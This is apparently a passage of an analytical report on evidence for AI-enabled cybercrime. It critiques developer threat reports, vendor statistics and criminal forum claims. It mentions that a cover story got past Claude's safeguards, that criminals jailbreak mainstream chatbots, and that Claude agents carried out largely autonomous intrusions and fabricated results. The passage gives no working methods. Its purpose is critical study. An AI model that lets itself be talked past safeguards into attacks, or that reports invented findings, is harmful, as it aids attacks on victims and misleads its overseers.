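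Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun had his own interest, since Meta released open-weight models, and a motive on Anthropic's part is not evidence that it invented the campaign. The Stack's example from 2024 is more telling, because Anthropic had trusted its model's output that time without checking it properly. Its security chief had claimed that a Claude model could find complex vulnerabilities with trivial prompting, and an outside researcher pointed out that the model appeared to have made up both the bug and the fix.

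*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), published in June, supplied some of the missing detail. It listed GTG-1002's methods in terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' techniques into 14 broad tactics. The group had used 30 techniques across 13 of the tactics, and ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security testing tools. Anthropic's next threat report, in September, included two kinds of detail that Easterly had asked for. It had sections of indicators for several new cases and, as the Florida radio station WDBO reported, snippets of malicious code and prompts.

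Later reports have made it harder to doubt that such an attack was possible. Anthropic reported in September that several unconnected groups were running similar operations, some with attack frameworks that anyone can download. In November 2026, Google, which has its own investigators, announced that Russian-speaking hackers had run a fully automated attack with a system called exploit_agent (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

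Guru and colleagues did not name a victim of GTG-1002, explain how Anthropic calculated the 80 to 90 percent figure, or publish the evidence for the link to China. They also did not compare Claude with the scripts it replaced, so Easterly's question is still unanswered.

### What 832 banned accounts can show

The June 2026 analysis was also Anthropic's first attempt to go beyond single cases. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, excluding banned accounts that lacked enough detail to identify the techniques. They summarized each account's activity and matched it to the ATT&CK catalogue, which gave 13,873 observations. They published the results as an interactive map, the LLM ATT&CK Navigator.

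Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About 69% sought help developing malware or other tools, while only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network). Some of the other 778 may have reached that stage without Claude's help.

Each account also received an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100, which adds points for how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the observed or potential impact. Risk formulas usually multiply such factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead because they wanted to flag cases with a missing piece. For example, someone who builds working malware but has no known victim still gets points for intent and for the model's help. This is sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate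 first, but it also means that the average score can rise while the number of victims stays the same. Guru and colleagues state that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

Their main finding was that the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. They took this as a sign that AI was helping attackers run more sophisticated operations more easily, but acknowledged that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

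It is possible to work out how much better the detection would have to be. Suppose that attackers did not change at all, and that Anthropic only became better at catching and documenting the riskier ones. To produce the whole rise, its chance of doing so, relative to its chance with low-risk accounts, would have to grow by a factor of

(56.1 ÷ 43.9) ÷ (33.5 ÷ 66.5) ≈ 2.5

That is a large rise for six months, and I expect changes in detection explain part of it, though perhaps not all. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025, near the middle of the study period, and responded by improving its filters for cyber misuse and working on early detection of autonomous attacks. Those changes would have mostly affected the second half of the period and caught mostly high-scoring accounts.

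Guru and colleagues also report that requests related to finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and those related to automated data theft by 6.2%, while requests for help with building tools fell by 12%. These changes fit a move towards live operations, but they are modest, and a filter that got better at detecting live operations would produce the same pattern. The median number of techniques per account stayed at 16. Claude also improved during the year, which could raise the points for the model's contribution even if attackers' requests stayed the same.

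No version of this analysis could measure uplift, because all 832 accounts used Claude and there is no group without AI to compare them with. Verizon included some of the results in its 2026 report on data breaches, so a trend that appears in both publications still comes from a single set of accounts.

### Selection, totals and confidence in the 2026 reports

In its September 2026 report, which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had chosen the most notable and novel cases and that they "aren't typical misuse". It defined uplift much as researchers do, and set out to judge it by speed, scale and depth.

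One criminal went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. The hacktivist with the stolen API keys, working alone, got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic's only comparison with attacks made without AI is its judgment that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. That is plausible for the hacktivist, who both broke into websites and built a search engine for tens of millions of stolen records. It is less clear for the criminals, who were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group already known for large data thefts.

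Anthropic also observed that several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step. It argued that greater autonomy reduces the effort each attack takes but leaves the potential gain largely unchanged. If so, autonomy should mainly produce volume uplift, with more attacks on targets that were previously not worth the effort.

The general conclusions go further than the cases support. Under the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", Anthropic wrote that AI had collapsed the gap between state-backed teams and individuals. Cases picked for their novelty can show that something is possible, but not how common it is. Anthropic's statement that it disrupted every operation it described has the same problem, because the report could not include operations that Anthropic never detected.

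One of the cases has a partial outside check. Anthropic described Russian-linked spies who tampered with hotel Wi-Fi systems to lead guests to malware, and noted that Microsoft had reported on the same method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. Microsoft's report supports the claim that these attacks took place, but the support is weaker if Microsoft found them through a tip from Anthropic, which shares intelligence with other companies. A match on the malware also doesn't confirm what Claude contributed.

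OpenAI's reports often make a useful distinction between AI activity and the rest of an operation. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), for example, has separate headings for AI activity, non-AI activity and impact. OpenAI and Anthropic both measure impact on the Breakout Scale, which sorts influence operations into six categories by how far their content spreads. OpenAI placed the August campaign at the low end of Category Three, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

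In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America that reached Category Five, the highest level OpenAI had yet disrupted (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). But the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), much of the published material was original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. By contrast, an advertising firm used Claude to mass-produce content for about 70 fake news sites, but its 8,913 articles drew little response, and Anthropic put the network in Category Two. In these two cases, the operation that depended less on AI reached more people, so an operation's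 impact is a poor guide to how much AI contributed to it.

OpenAI's recent reports contain much less about hacking. Its February 2026 report cited no direct use of ChatGPT in offensive hacking, and an official said the company knew of no automated attacks carried out through it, though some investigations were still open. Hackers may have preferred Claude Code, or OpenAI may have looked harder for propaganda than for hacking. The number of accounts investigated and banned for each type of misuse would help distinguish these explanations. Even Guru and colleagues, who gave an exact sample size, did not say how many banned accounts they had left out.

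Google can see more than a company that only runs a model. The May 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* drew on use of its Gemini models, its own research and the work of Mandiant, its incident response firm, so in principle Google can follow an attack from the prompt to the victim's network. But outsiders can't check some of its findings. According to HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*, Google withheld the name of the affected software when it announced the first known AI-built exploit for a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

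In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said that attackers' operations "have benefited" from AI. The title's claim about adoption, if true, makes this claim about uplift harder to test, because there are no attackers without AI to compare with.

The developers mostly express confidence in words rather than numbers. Anthropic called the students in its Changsha case "likely" residents of the city and their discoveries "possible" zero-days, and said it could not confirm who had paid for the fake news sites. These distinctions help, but a reader can't tell whether "likely" means 60% or 95%, or check afterwards how often such judgments were right.

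### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to stay silent

A report about dangerous misuse can also be an advertisement. On 16 November 2026, Google published both its latest threat report and *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes a Gemini-based security product as the answer to autonomous attacks. In the GTG-1002 report, Anthropic urged security teams to try AI for defence and mentioned that its own investigators had used Claude extensively. Combs (2026) noted in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* that some critics go further and accuse AI companies of spreading panic to show off how powerful their models are.

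Reports can also serve a developer's political position. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a campaign originating in China that criticised OpenAI and the construction of American data centres. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own accounts, but called the campaign significant because it considered AI infrastructure a foundation of American technological leadership. OpenAI needs those data centres and benefits if people associate opposition to them with China.

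Companies also attract attention by announcing firsts. Anthropic announced the first reported AI-orchestrated spying campaign, and Google announced the first AI-developed zero-day exploit and the first fully automated attack. Each claim depends on how the company distinguishes between assistance, orchestration and automation.

However, a developer that publishes a case also admits that its product helped to commit a crime. The GTG-1002 report told customers, regulators and victims' lawyers that Claude had helped hackers break into government agencies, and that a simple cover story had got past its safeguards. Anthropic even asked why it should keep releasing such models. The report also admitted that Claude invented results, which made the model look less capable. A company that cared only about advertising would probably have left that out.

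The pressure to stay silent is harder to see because silence leaves no document. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. A company that had failed to detect such activity could honestly have written the same sentence, though there may well have been no activity to detect, since those models have additional safeguards.

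The public record could both overstate how severe a typical case of misuse is and understate how many cases there are. If developers publish only the most novel cases, misuse looks more sophisticated than it usually is. It also looks rarer than it is when cases go undetected or unpublished.

Several kinds of evidence would help show which effect is larger. Victims and incident response firms could compare a developer's account of an attack with their own logs. If developers regularly counted more intrusions or credited the model with more of the work than the logs support, that would suggest exaggeration. Investigators could also collect attacks in which they found a developer's API keys or prompts on the victim's machines, and see how many of these the developer had disclosed. A low share would suggest that the developer either missed many attacks or didn't disclose the ones it found. To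 find out how many attacks a developer misses, authorised testers could run simulated attacks from ordinary accounts and record how many it caught.

The dates of a few dozen reports would also show whether developers publish faster when a product launch or a vote on regulation is near, and slower when a case embarrasses them. The most direct test would be for an independent auditor to read a random sample of banned accounts under a confidentiality agreement and compare it with the cases the developer chose to publish. The agreement would protect victims and detection methods, and the audit would supply the total missing from the published reports.

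## How security vendors arrive at their percentages

Security vendors can see what happens on a victim's network, which AI developers mostly can't. But many of the percentages vendors publish don't come from examining attacks. Some vendors decide that a criminal group uses AI and count everything the group does as AI-assisted, some ask victims what they think happened, and some count malicious files. The results range from 3% to more than 80%, and they aren't comparable because each is a percentage of something different.

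### Eight gangs out of ten

One of the most repeated figures came from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security. The paper attributed 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks in 2024, or 80.83%, to groups that use AI.

The 2,272 is the sum of all attacks by eight gangs, from LockBit with 815 to FunkSec with 74. Once the researchers had labelled a gang as an AI user, every one of its attacks counted, whatever happened in it. A more careful count would be

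AI-enabled attacks = n₁u₁ + n₂u₂ + … + n₈u₈

where n is the number of attacks by each gang and u is the share of those attacks in which the gang used AI. The paper's figure is the result when every u equals 1. If LockBit used AI in a tenth of its attacks, its contribution would fall from 815 to about 82. A value of 1 is especially unlikely for gangs like LockBit that rent their software to affiliates, because the core group's use of AI reveals little about how each affiliate breaks in.

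The total of 2,811 attacks is a bigger problem. A later table in the paper gives yearly attacks for the "top 10 AI-associated" ransomware gangs, which are the same eight plus Play and Medusa, and its 2024 column adds up to exactly 2,811. So the total apparently covers only attacks by ten gangs that the researchers already associated with AI, not all the ransomware attacks recorded that year. The 80.83% is the share of those attacks that eight of the ten gangs carried out. If Play and Medusa are also counted as AI-associated, as the table labels them, the share is 100%. Attacks by gangs with no connection to AI could not have lowered the percentage, because they were never in the total.

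The evidence for the labels was also weak. For LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and Black Basta, Siegel and colleagues cited advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Gooding (2025) reports in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of the CISA advisories in the paper mentions AI. For Akira, Siegel and colleagues cited a web page with a headline about experts who expected the gang to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, which is not evidence of what it did in 2024. For Cactus, they cited a security company's account of how its product caught an infection.

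FunkSec is the clearest exception. The source for it was an analysis by the security company Check Point that described the gang as AI-powered, and CSIS notes that FunkSec openly acknowledged using AI for parts of its code. If FunkSec were the only gang on the list that used AI, the share would be 74 out of 2,811, or 2.6%. That is probably too low, since Black Basta's leaked conversations show its members using ChatGPT, although drafting some phishing messages with a chatbot does not make every Black Basta attack AI-driven.

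The claim also grew stronger within the paper. The section on the data attributes the attacks to gangs that use AI, while the executive summary describes 80% of ransomware attacks as driven by AI. Press coverage repeated the stronger version. Security Boulevard's *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) reported that attackers "used AI 80.8% of the time", and TechRadar ran the headline *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*.

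The paper was dated April 2025, but the backlash came only in late October. Kevin Beaumont, who soon also criticised Anthropic's GTG-1002 report, called it "absolutely ridiculous". He objected that the gang REvil, which the paper said used AI to set its ransom demands, was active before the boom in generative AI. The paper also gave WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading attacks from 2017, as examples of AI-powered malware. By 31 October, MIT had taken the paper offline. Siegel said that a revised version was in progress and that the original aim was to draw attention to attackers' growing use of AI, according to Techzine, which relied on reporting by The Register.

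Two of the paper's four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells AI-driven software that quantifies cyber risk. The paper recommended this kind of software and cited Safe Security's website in support. Gooding adds that companies pay to join the MIT programme that published the paper, and Techzine reported that two MIT professors sat on Safe Security's board. This doesn't prove that anyone deliberately inflated the number, and the arithmetic would be just as wrong if the authors had no ties to a vendor. But the MIT name probably helped the number spread, because readers took the paper for independent academic work.

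### CrowdStrike's 89%

CrowdStrike reports 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024. This figure also classifies attacks by who carried them out. CrowdStrike uses "adversary" to mean a group that it tracks under a name it chose, such as Punk Spider for Akira. Read literally, the figure counts attacks by groups that use AI, and those groups may have used AI in only a small share of them.

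The labels cause a further problem for growth rates because they can change from one year to the next. Suppose analysts know of ten groups that used AI in 2024, and each carried out 20 attacks, or 200 in total. In 2025 the analysts discover that eight more groups use AI, and all 18 groups carry out 21 attacks each. The new total is 378, a rise of 89%. But if the eight groups were already using AI in 2024 and also carried out 20 attacks each that year, the correct total for 2024 was 360, and the real rise was 5%.

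A single large gang can have the same effect. CSIS puts Akira's victims at more than 250 organisations, and CrowdStrike thinks groups with moderate resources, like Akira, are likely to benefit most from AI. If analysts added such a gang to the list between one year and the next, hundreds of attacks could enter the count at once.

The eight extra groups may have started using AI in 2025. If so, 89% would be a fair measure of how much crime comes from groups that have adopted AI, though not of uplift. To separate new adoption from new discoveries, CrowdStrike would have to publish each year's list of groups, with the date of the first evidence that each group used AI. The number of attacks behind the percentage would also help, but CSIS does not give it. An 89% rise could be from 9 attacks to 17 or from 900 to 1,701.

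CrowdStrike's figure is better than most in one respect. The company has telemetry from its customers' computers and investigates intrusions, so the attacks it counts probably happened, and the only doubt is whether they were correctly labeled as involving AI.

### Asking the victims

Semperis sells protection for identity systems, the directories that control who can log in to a company's network. Its 2026 survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals was the source of the CBS News headline that linked AI to 84% of ransomware attacks. Semperis claims on the web page for its *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026) that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way".

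The first sentence of the CBS article instead gives 84% as the share of surveyed victims who experienced an attack that used AI. The two versions would be equivalent if each victim had suffered one attack, but 69% of respondents reported that ransomware gangs had targeted them several times within a year. Suppose 100 victims each suffered three attacks, and 84 of them thought AI played a part in one of the three. Then 84% of victims experienced an AI-enabled attack, but only 84 of 300 attacks, or 28%, used AI.

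It isn't clear how many of the 1,200 were victims. *Ransomware gangs threaten Australian executives & families* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the sample as executives at organisations that ransomware had hit in the past 12 months, which would make all of them victims. Semperis' web page uses both "respondents" and "victims" but gives no number for either. The number of victims has little effect on the margin of error. With a random sample of 1,200 victims, chance alone would move the result by about two percentage points in either direction, and with 600 victims by about three.

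The meaning of "in some way" matters much more. Semperis also reported that 40% of respondents were victims of an "AI-based" attack, which is less than half of 84%. The difference may be explained by the 44% of victims who said that attackers had exploited the company's own AI agents or systems, since 40 and 44 add up to 84. This could be a coincidence, or respondents could have chosen between the two answers and Semperis could have added them together. In that case, more than half of the 84% would be companies whose own AI tools were exploited, which is a different problem from criminals using a model to plan attacks or write malware.

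The exact question would settle this, but Semperis' web page does not include it. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 victims by another security company, does include its questions, along with the number of people who answered them.

Even when a question is well worded, victims can't tell the vendor more than they know. A victim could have good evidence that attackers used AI if investigators found prompts in the malware, or a stolen API key that the attackers had used to reach a model. Most victims can judge only from a phishing email with suspiciously good grammar and a year of news coverage about AI.

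Some of the other answers in the survey give a rough idea of how readily respondents said yes. According to Semperis, 19% of ransomware victims reported a physical intrusion by the attackers, and 23% reported that someone had "swatted" the targets or their families, meaning made a hoax emergency call to send armed police to them. If 600 respondents were victims, 19% is 114 organisations that ransomware gangs physically broke into within a year. Many of these gangs operate from other countries, and more than a hundred break-ins should have led to many police reports. It seems likelier that some respondents said yes too readily or understood "intrusion" loosely. A general readiness to say yes can raise every percentage in a survey, unlike the single extreme answer that Florêncio and Herley warned about. The answers about AI are probably even less reliable, because most respondents can't know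 whether attackers used it, while they should know whether someone broke into their office.

A second vendor survey produced similar results. Proofpoint (2026) questioned 953 security professionals in March and April. Among organisations that had suffered a ransomware attack, 28% said AI had made the attack significantly more effective and 37% said somewhat more effective. Proofpoint adds these together and writes on the report's download page that 65% "confirmed" AI's effect, though its press release uses the word "said". Only 9% reported no evidence of AI.

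Proofpoint's survey doesn't confirm Semperis', because both asked people in the same profession, who read the same news, about something that few of them could observe. Two surveys can agree because both are right, or because their respondents share the same impression. Harlan Carvey, a threat analyst whom Gooding quotes, made this point about an earlier CrowdStrike survey, in which 38% of security chiefs ranked AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. Such surveys measure what people fear, which is useful to know, but they don't count attacks.

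### Twelve files out of 405

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, arrived at a much lower figure, 3%. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), researchers collected 405 malicious files with some link to AI and searched the company's telemetry for them. Only 12 had turned up on customers' computers.

The researchers took the files from the company's own analysis system, published research and VirusTotal, a public website that scans uploaded files with dozens of antivirus programs. They defined AI-enabled malware very broadly, counting any file where AI was part of how it worked, how the attackers delivered it or just how they branded it. The 405 files therefore include programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency and whose only link to AI is "ChatGPT" in the filename.

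Most of the files that never reached a customer were demonstrations by researchers. Many were set up to attack only the computer they ran on, or kept detailed logs that no criminal would want to leave behind. Others came from companies that had uploaded well-known AI malware to test their own defences, often several times within a few hours. The rest were ordinary malware with AI branding. This is the most useful part of the study, because it shows how misleading it would be to treat the amount of AI malware on VirusTotal as a measure of crime.

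The 12 files that reached customers are a mixed group too. Eight were versions of FunkSec's ransomware, which several researchers think the gang wrote partly with a language model. (Unit 42 mentions seven in its text but lists eight file fingerprints, and only eight brings the total to 12.) One of the others was in the dataset only because the attackers delivered it alongside AI-themed bait. The most widespread file, a fake recipe app, reached more than 50 organisations. Unit 42 calls it a trojanized AI application, but describes no AI in how it works. Since that one file reached more organisations than many gangs attack in a year, the number of files is also a poor guide to the number of victims.

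Unit 42 started with 405 files that someone had already linked to AI and found that 12 of them, or 3%, had reached customers. This is not the share of real attacks that involve AI. To find that share, researchers would have to start with all the malware on customers' computers and check how much of it AI had helped to write. If criminals had written thousands of those files with a chatbot and nobody had noticed, Unit 42's result would still be 12 out of 405.

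AI can also help attackers in ways that don't involve malware. According to CSIS, 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 used no malware, often because the attackers had stolen a valid password. If a model wrote the email that tricked someone into revealing that password, Unit 42 would have no malicious file to find.

The data were also more than a year old when Unit 42 published the study in August 2026. The records from customers' computers cover December 2024 to June 2025, so they end before the GTG-1002 campaign, and well before the school attack and the automated attack that Google described. The 3% is therefore good evidence that most files known as AI malware were not hitting Palo Alto Networks' customers in early 2025, but it is very little evidence about late 2026.

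A scale would be more informative than a yes-or-no label for this kind of study, because a yes-or-no label counts a miner with "ChatGPT" in its filename the same as a program that gets its next command from a model. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future uses a scale in *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026), which grades malware by how much AI contributes to it. It found that most AI-enabled malware in the first half of 2026 was at levels 1 to 3, where attackers use AI to improve existing tools and methods rather than to run attacks autonomously.

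### PromptLock

In late August 2025, the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware, on VirusTotal. PromptLock became famous before it was identified as research code. It contained written instructions for an open-weight model from OpenAI, which used them to write new scripts during the attack. The scripts searched the victim's files, copied the interesting ones and encrypted them.

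About a week later, it emerged that engineers at New York University had built PromptLock as a prototype for an academic paper, *Ransomware 3.0*, and had uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it. No one had used it in an attack. ESET updated its announcement but maintained that PromptLock was the first known example of AI-powered ransomware.

ESET had been fairly careful. Its first announcement described PromptLock as a probable proof of concept or unfinished work, and ESET had not seen it in a real attack. The confusion came mostly from the word "ransomware", which can mean a type of program or a crime. ESET was right that the program existed, but many readers thought criminals had started using it.

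Cases like this can inflate a count more than once. The prototype is one file on VirusTotal. After the news breaks, companies upload copies to check whether their defences would catch it, as Unit 42 observed with other publicised samples. Each modified copy has a new fingerprint. In the reporting equation, the prototype and its copies all count as false reports (F), because there were no actual attacks.

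Siegel and colleagues had made a similar mistake a few months earlier. They gave WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of malware that acts on its own, and EyeSpy as a more recent one. EyeSpy was a security company's demonstration, and the title of the source they cited includes the words "proof-of-concept". A prototype can show what attackers might soon be able to do, which is why the NYU engineers built theirs, but it should not be counted as an attack.

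### What vendors gain, and what a mistake costs them

Vendors' findings often match the products they sell. Semperis found that 87% of attacks compromised identity systems, and it had described itself as a provider of "AI-powered identity security" when announcing the previous year's survey (Semperis, 2025). Proofpoint concluded that AI helps ransomware gangs mainly through phishing and impersonation, which its email filters are supposed to stop. CrowdStrike uses the results page of its *State of Ransomware Survey* to tell readers that they need "AI-enabled defenses". Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware, commissioned a survey on AI and ransomware with only 100 respondents, so chance alone could move a result by up to ten percentage points.

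Some of the strongest scepticism also comes from vendors. *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) covers a talk that Selena Larson, a researcher at Proofpoint, gave at a conference in Dublin on 11 November 2026. She called the idea that AI automatically makes attackers better at hacking "marketing nonsense". Larson described a phishing gang, TA4903, whose messages got worse after it adopted AI. Its emails often didn't match their subject lines, and some had no text. In another case, attackers used language models to write exploits for browser vulnerabilities, but the code often failed and was so noisy that defenders could easily spot it.

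Less than four months earlier, Larson's employer had announced that AI was making ransomware "significantly more successful". That claim rests on the survey of victims' opinions, while Larson studies captured emails and malware. She also accepted that AI has made campaigns faster and easier to scale. In Murray and colleagues' terms, Larson allows for volume uplift but thinks efficacy uplift is small, and below 1 for some gangs.

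Captured malware is better evidence than a victim's impression, and a researcher who contradicts her own company's press release is probably not motivated by marketing. But her examples have a selection problem. Blank emails and broken code are easy to recognise as the work of a careless AI user, while a good phishing email written by a model looks like one written by a person, so Proofpoint may never count it as AI. If analysts identify AI mostly by its mistakes, they will conclude that it makes attackers sloppy.

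Vendors with established products also have a commercial reason to play AI down and tell customers that new attacks need no new defence. Sophos' *Active Adversary Report 2026* (2026), based on 661 cases that the company handled up to October 2025, quotes a Sophos expert's view that AI is "adding scale and noise but not yet replacing attackers". It then recommends the fundamentals, including round-the-clock monitoring by an outside service, which Sophos sells. Unit 42's malware study similarly reassures existing customers by reporting that Palo Alto Networks' products blocked every sample that would otherwise have reached them.

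Palo Alto Networks has published both warnings that AI is accelerating attacks and doubts about its impact in the same year. It announced Unit 42's 2026 incident response report under the title *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* and advised customers to give their security teams AI and automation. In *AI, Automation and Attacks*, Unit 42's later commentary on the report, threat intelligence director Andy Piazza blamed part of the hype on market demand for "AI impact" and said he had seen no meaningful shift in attackers' capabilities. His colleague Richard Emerson put more weight on what attackers had already achieved, citing a case in which an AI agent worked through an extortion operation from end to end, though not fully on its own.

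Vendors also face lopsided costs when they are wrong. Suppose a vendor is unsure whether a new threat is real. If it stays quiet and the threat turns out to be real, it may lose customers, at a cost M. If it warns and nothing happens, it suffers some embarrassment, at a cost A. When p is the probability that the threat is real, warning is the cheaper choice whenever

p > A ÷ (A + M)

If missing a threat is 19 times as bad as raising a false alarm, a vendor should warn about anything with more than a 5% chance of being real. A vendor could follow this rule honestly and still be wrong about most of its warnings. The rule is reasonable for a smoke detector, but a reader who takes each warning to mean the threat is probably real will overestimate the danger.

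Much of the harm from false alarms falls on customers. Gooding, who writes for the software security company Socket, argues that inflated figures affect how organisations set priorities and spend money. In the same article, Beaumont says the real causes of ransomware are stolen passwords and missing multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). His statement in October 2025 that he had never seen an "AI ransomware" incident is now out of date, but his advice on passwords still applies to most of the attacks in which AI has turned up. Companies would probably do better to fix their logins before buying tools against autonomous malware.

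How quickly a vendor has to correct an overstatement seems to depend on whether anyone can prove it wrong. ESET had to correct its account within about a week because the people who built PromptLock could identify their own work. The MIT paper stood for half a year, and critics could refute it only because it named the gangs and listed their attacks. Nobody outside Semperis can check the 84% figure this way unless the company releases its questions and the answers.

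## What criminals claim about AI and what their records show

Attackers who talk about AI in public usually want something from their audience. Their private records are more reliable, but researchers see these only when someone leaks them or leaves a server unprotected.

### Why an attacker might boast or keep quiet

A criminal who sells hacking tools can probably charge more for one that seems to contain AI. A ransomware gang might tell a victim that AI has read the stolen files and picked out the most embarrassing ones, because a frightened victim is more likely to pay. Being the first to master a new technique also brings status on a hacking forum.

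Criminals can have equally good reasons to hide their AI use. An attacker who explains in public how he uses Claude gives Anthropic a way to find his account. A trick for getting past a model's refusals may stop working once the developer hears of it, and a way of making money earns less once others copy it. On coding-focused forums, anyone who wants respect also has a reason to pass AI-written code off as his own. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) found in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that members of these forums often saw AI use as a violation of their craft, and many claimed to recognise AI-written code by its style.

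These motives also affect who speaks up. In a late 2023 forum discussion about making money from AI-generated influencers, one member argued that the few who succeed avoid attention, while some who fail become "gurus" and pretend to have succeeded. If that is typical, many public claims about AI come from people for whom it did not work.

### A market full of cheats

In 2009, two years before they criticized loss surveys, Herley and Florêncio examined the chat channels where criminals sold stolen card numbers, phishing kits and hijacked computers. Card numbers cost between 50 cents and $12, even when thousands of dollars were available on the card. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, Herley and Florêncio asked why anyone would sell $2,000 for 50 cents.

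They argued that the channels were full of "rippers", sellers who take the money and deliver nothing or something worthless. Buyers can't tell rippers from honest sellers. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to show that this kind of uncertainty can destroy a market.

Suppose the quality q of a hacking tool can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The seller will accept any price above q, and a buyer would pay up to 1.5q, so every tool would sell if buyers could see its quality. But they can't. At a price p, only sellers whose tools are worth less than p will offer them, so the average quality on offer is p ÷ 2. The most a buyer will pay for a tool of average quality is

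1.5 × (p ÷ 2) = 0.75p

This is less than the price, whatever the price is, so nobody buys anything.

Real criminal markets survive, but Herley and Florêncio argue that rippers impose a kind of tax on every purchase. In their example, a stolen card number costs $3.50, a genuine one earns the buyer $35 on average, and buyers insist on doubling their money. If c is the share of card numbers that come from rippers, then

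$35 × (1 − c) = 2 × $3.50

and c is 80%. Out of every 1,000 card numbers sold, honest sellers earn $700 and rippers earn $2,800. The figures are only an illustration, because none of the studies that Herley and Florêncio reviewed had confirmed a single sale.

Criminals with reliable partners can avoid rippers, who cheat other criminals, by dealing only with each other. This leaves the open market to newcomers, rippers and people who can't make money from what they have. Herley and Florêncio conclude that the goods sold there are easy to get and hard to profit from. By the same reasoning, someone with an AI tool that reliably broke into companies would probably use it or share it with a few partners rather than rent it cheaply to strangers.

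Adding up advertisements can therefore produce totals that are far too high. Symantec estimated the potential value of the card numbers it saw on sale at $5.3 billion. Herley and Florêncio got $82 million by assuming that a quarter of them sold and that buyers doubled their money. They thought even that figure was high.

The argument is somewhat weaker for chatbots than for stolen cards, because a buyer can check in a few minutes whether a chatbot answers forbidden questions. But it takes much longer to find out whether its malware gets past antivirus software, or whether the seller is keeping a copy of every prompt. Phishing kits on the old channels often contained hidden code that also sent the stolen passwords to the kit's author.

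### WormGPT and what was behind it

In 2023 sellers began to advertise chatbots for criminals, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. Hughes and colleagues reproduce an advertisement from early that year, with the product's name removed. The seller promised an alternative to ChatGPT that would do "everything blackhat related", meaning any kind of criminal hacking, and let users break the law from home without being traced. The listed features were more modest and included fast replies, unlimited characters and the option to save results in a text file.

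In a 2024 forum post, the people behind one widely reported product described it as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and wrote that anyone could get equal or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT itself, which means tricking it into ignoring its safeguards. The product may have been weaker than that description suggests, since they also revealed that it ran on GPT-J 6B, a small model that anyone could download. By then they had a reason to play it down, because they were complaining that press coverage was harming them. But they named a specific model, and in doing so revealed the product's main secret.

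Other products had equally ordinary origins. Hughes and colleagues cite *Malla*, a study by Lin and colleagues that investigated 212 such services in 2023 and traced them to only eight underlying systems. Counting the services would therefore overstate the number of systems by a factor of about 26. At least some of the services worked, though, because Lin and colleagues used them to write phishing emails and websites, as well as basic exploit code.

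Most forum members who discussed these tools wanted free access or speculated about the future of hacking. Some were excited that a chatbot would talk about crime at all, although the conversations they posted were mostly very general. Others complained that the tools could not produce working code without a lot of expert help. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had used the tools successfully to learn hacking or build something that worked.

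Interest faded after early 2024, and members turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. By late 2024 they were complaining that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. The rippers adapted too, and in 2026 Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in scams, many of which offered fake access to Claude.

### The Cambridge study of forum posts

These findings come from the broadest study so far of how forum members use AI. Hughes and colleagues searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (programming by telling a model what to build). They kept 97,895 discussion threads started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025.

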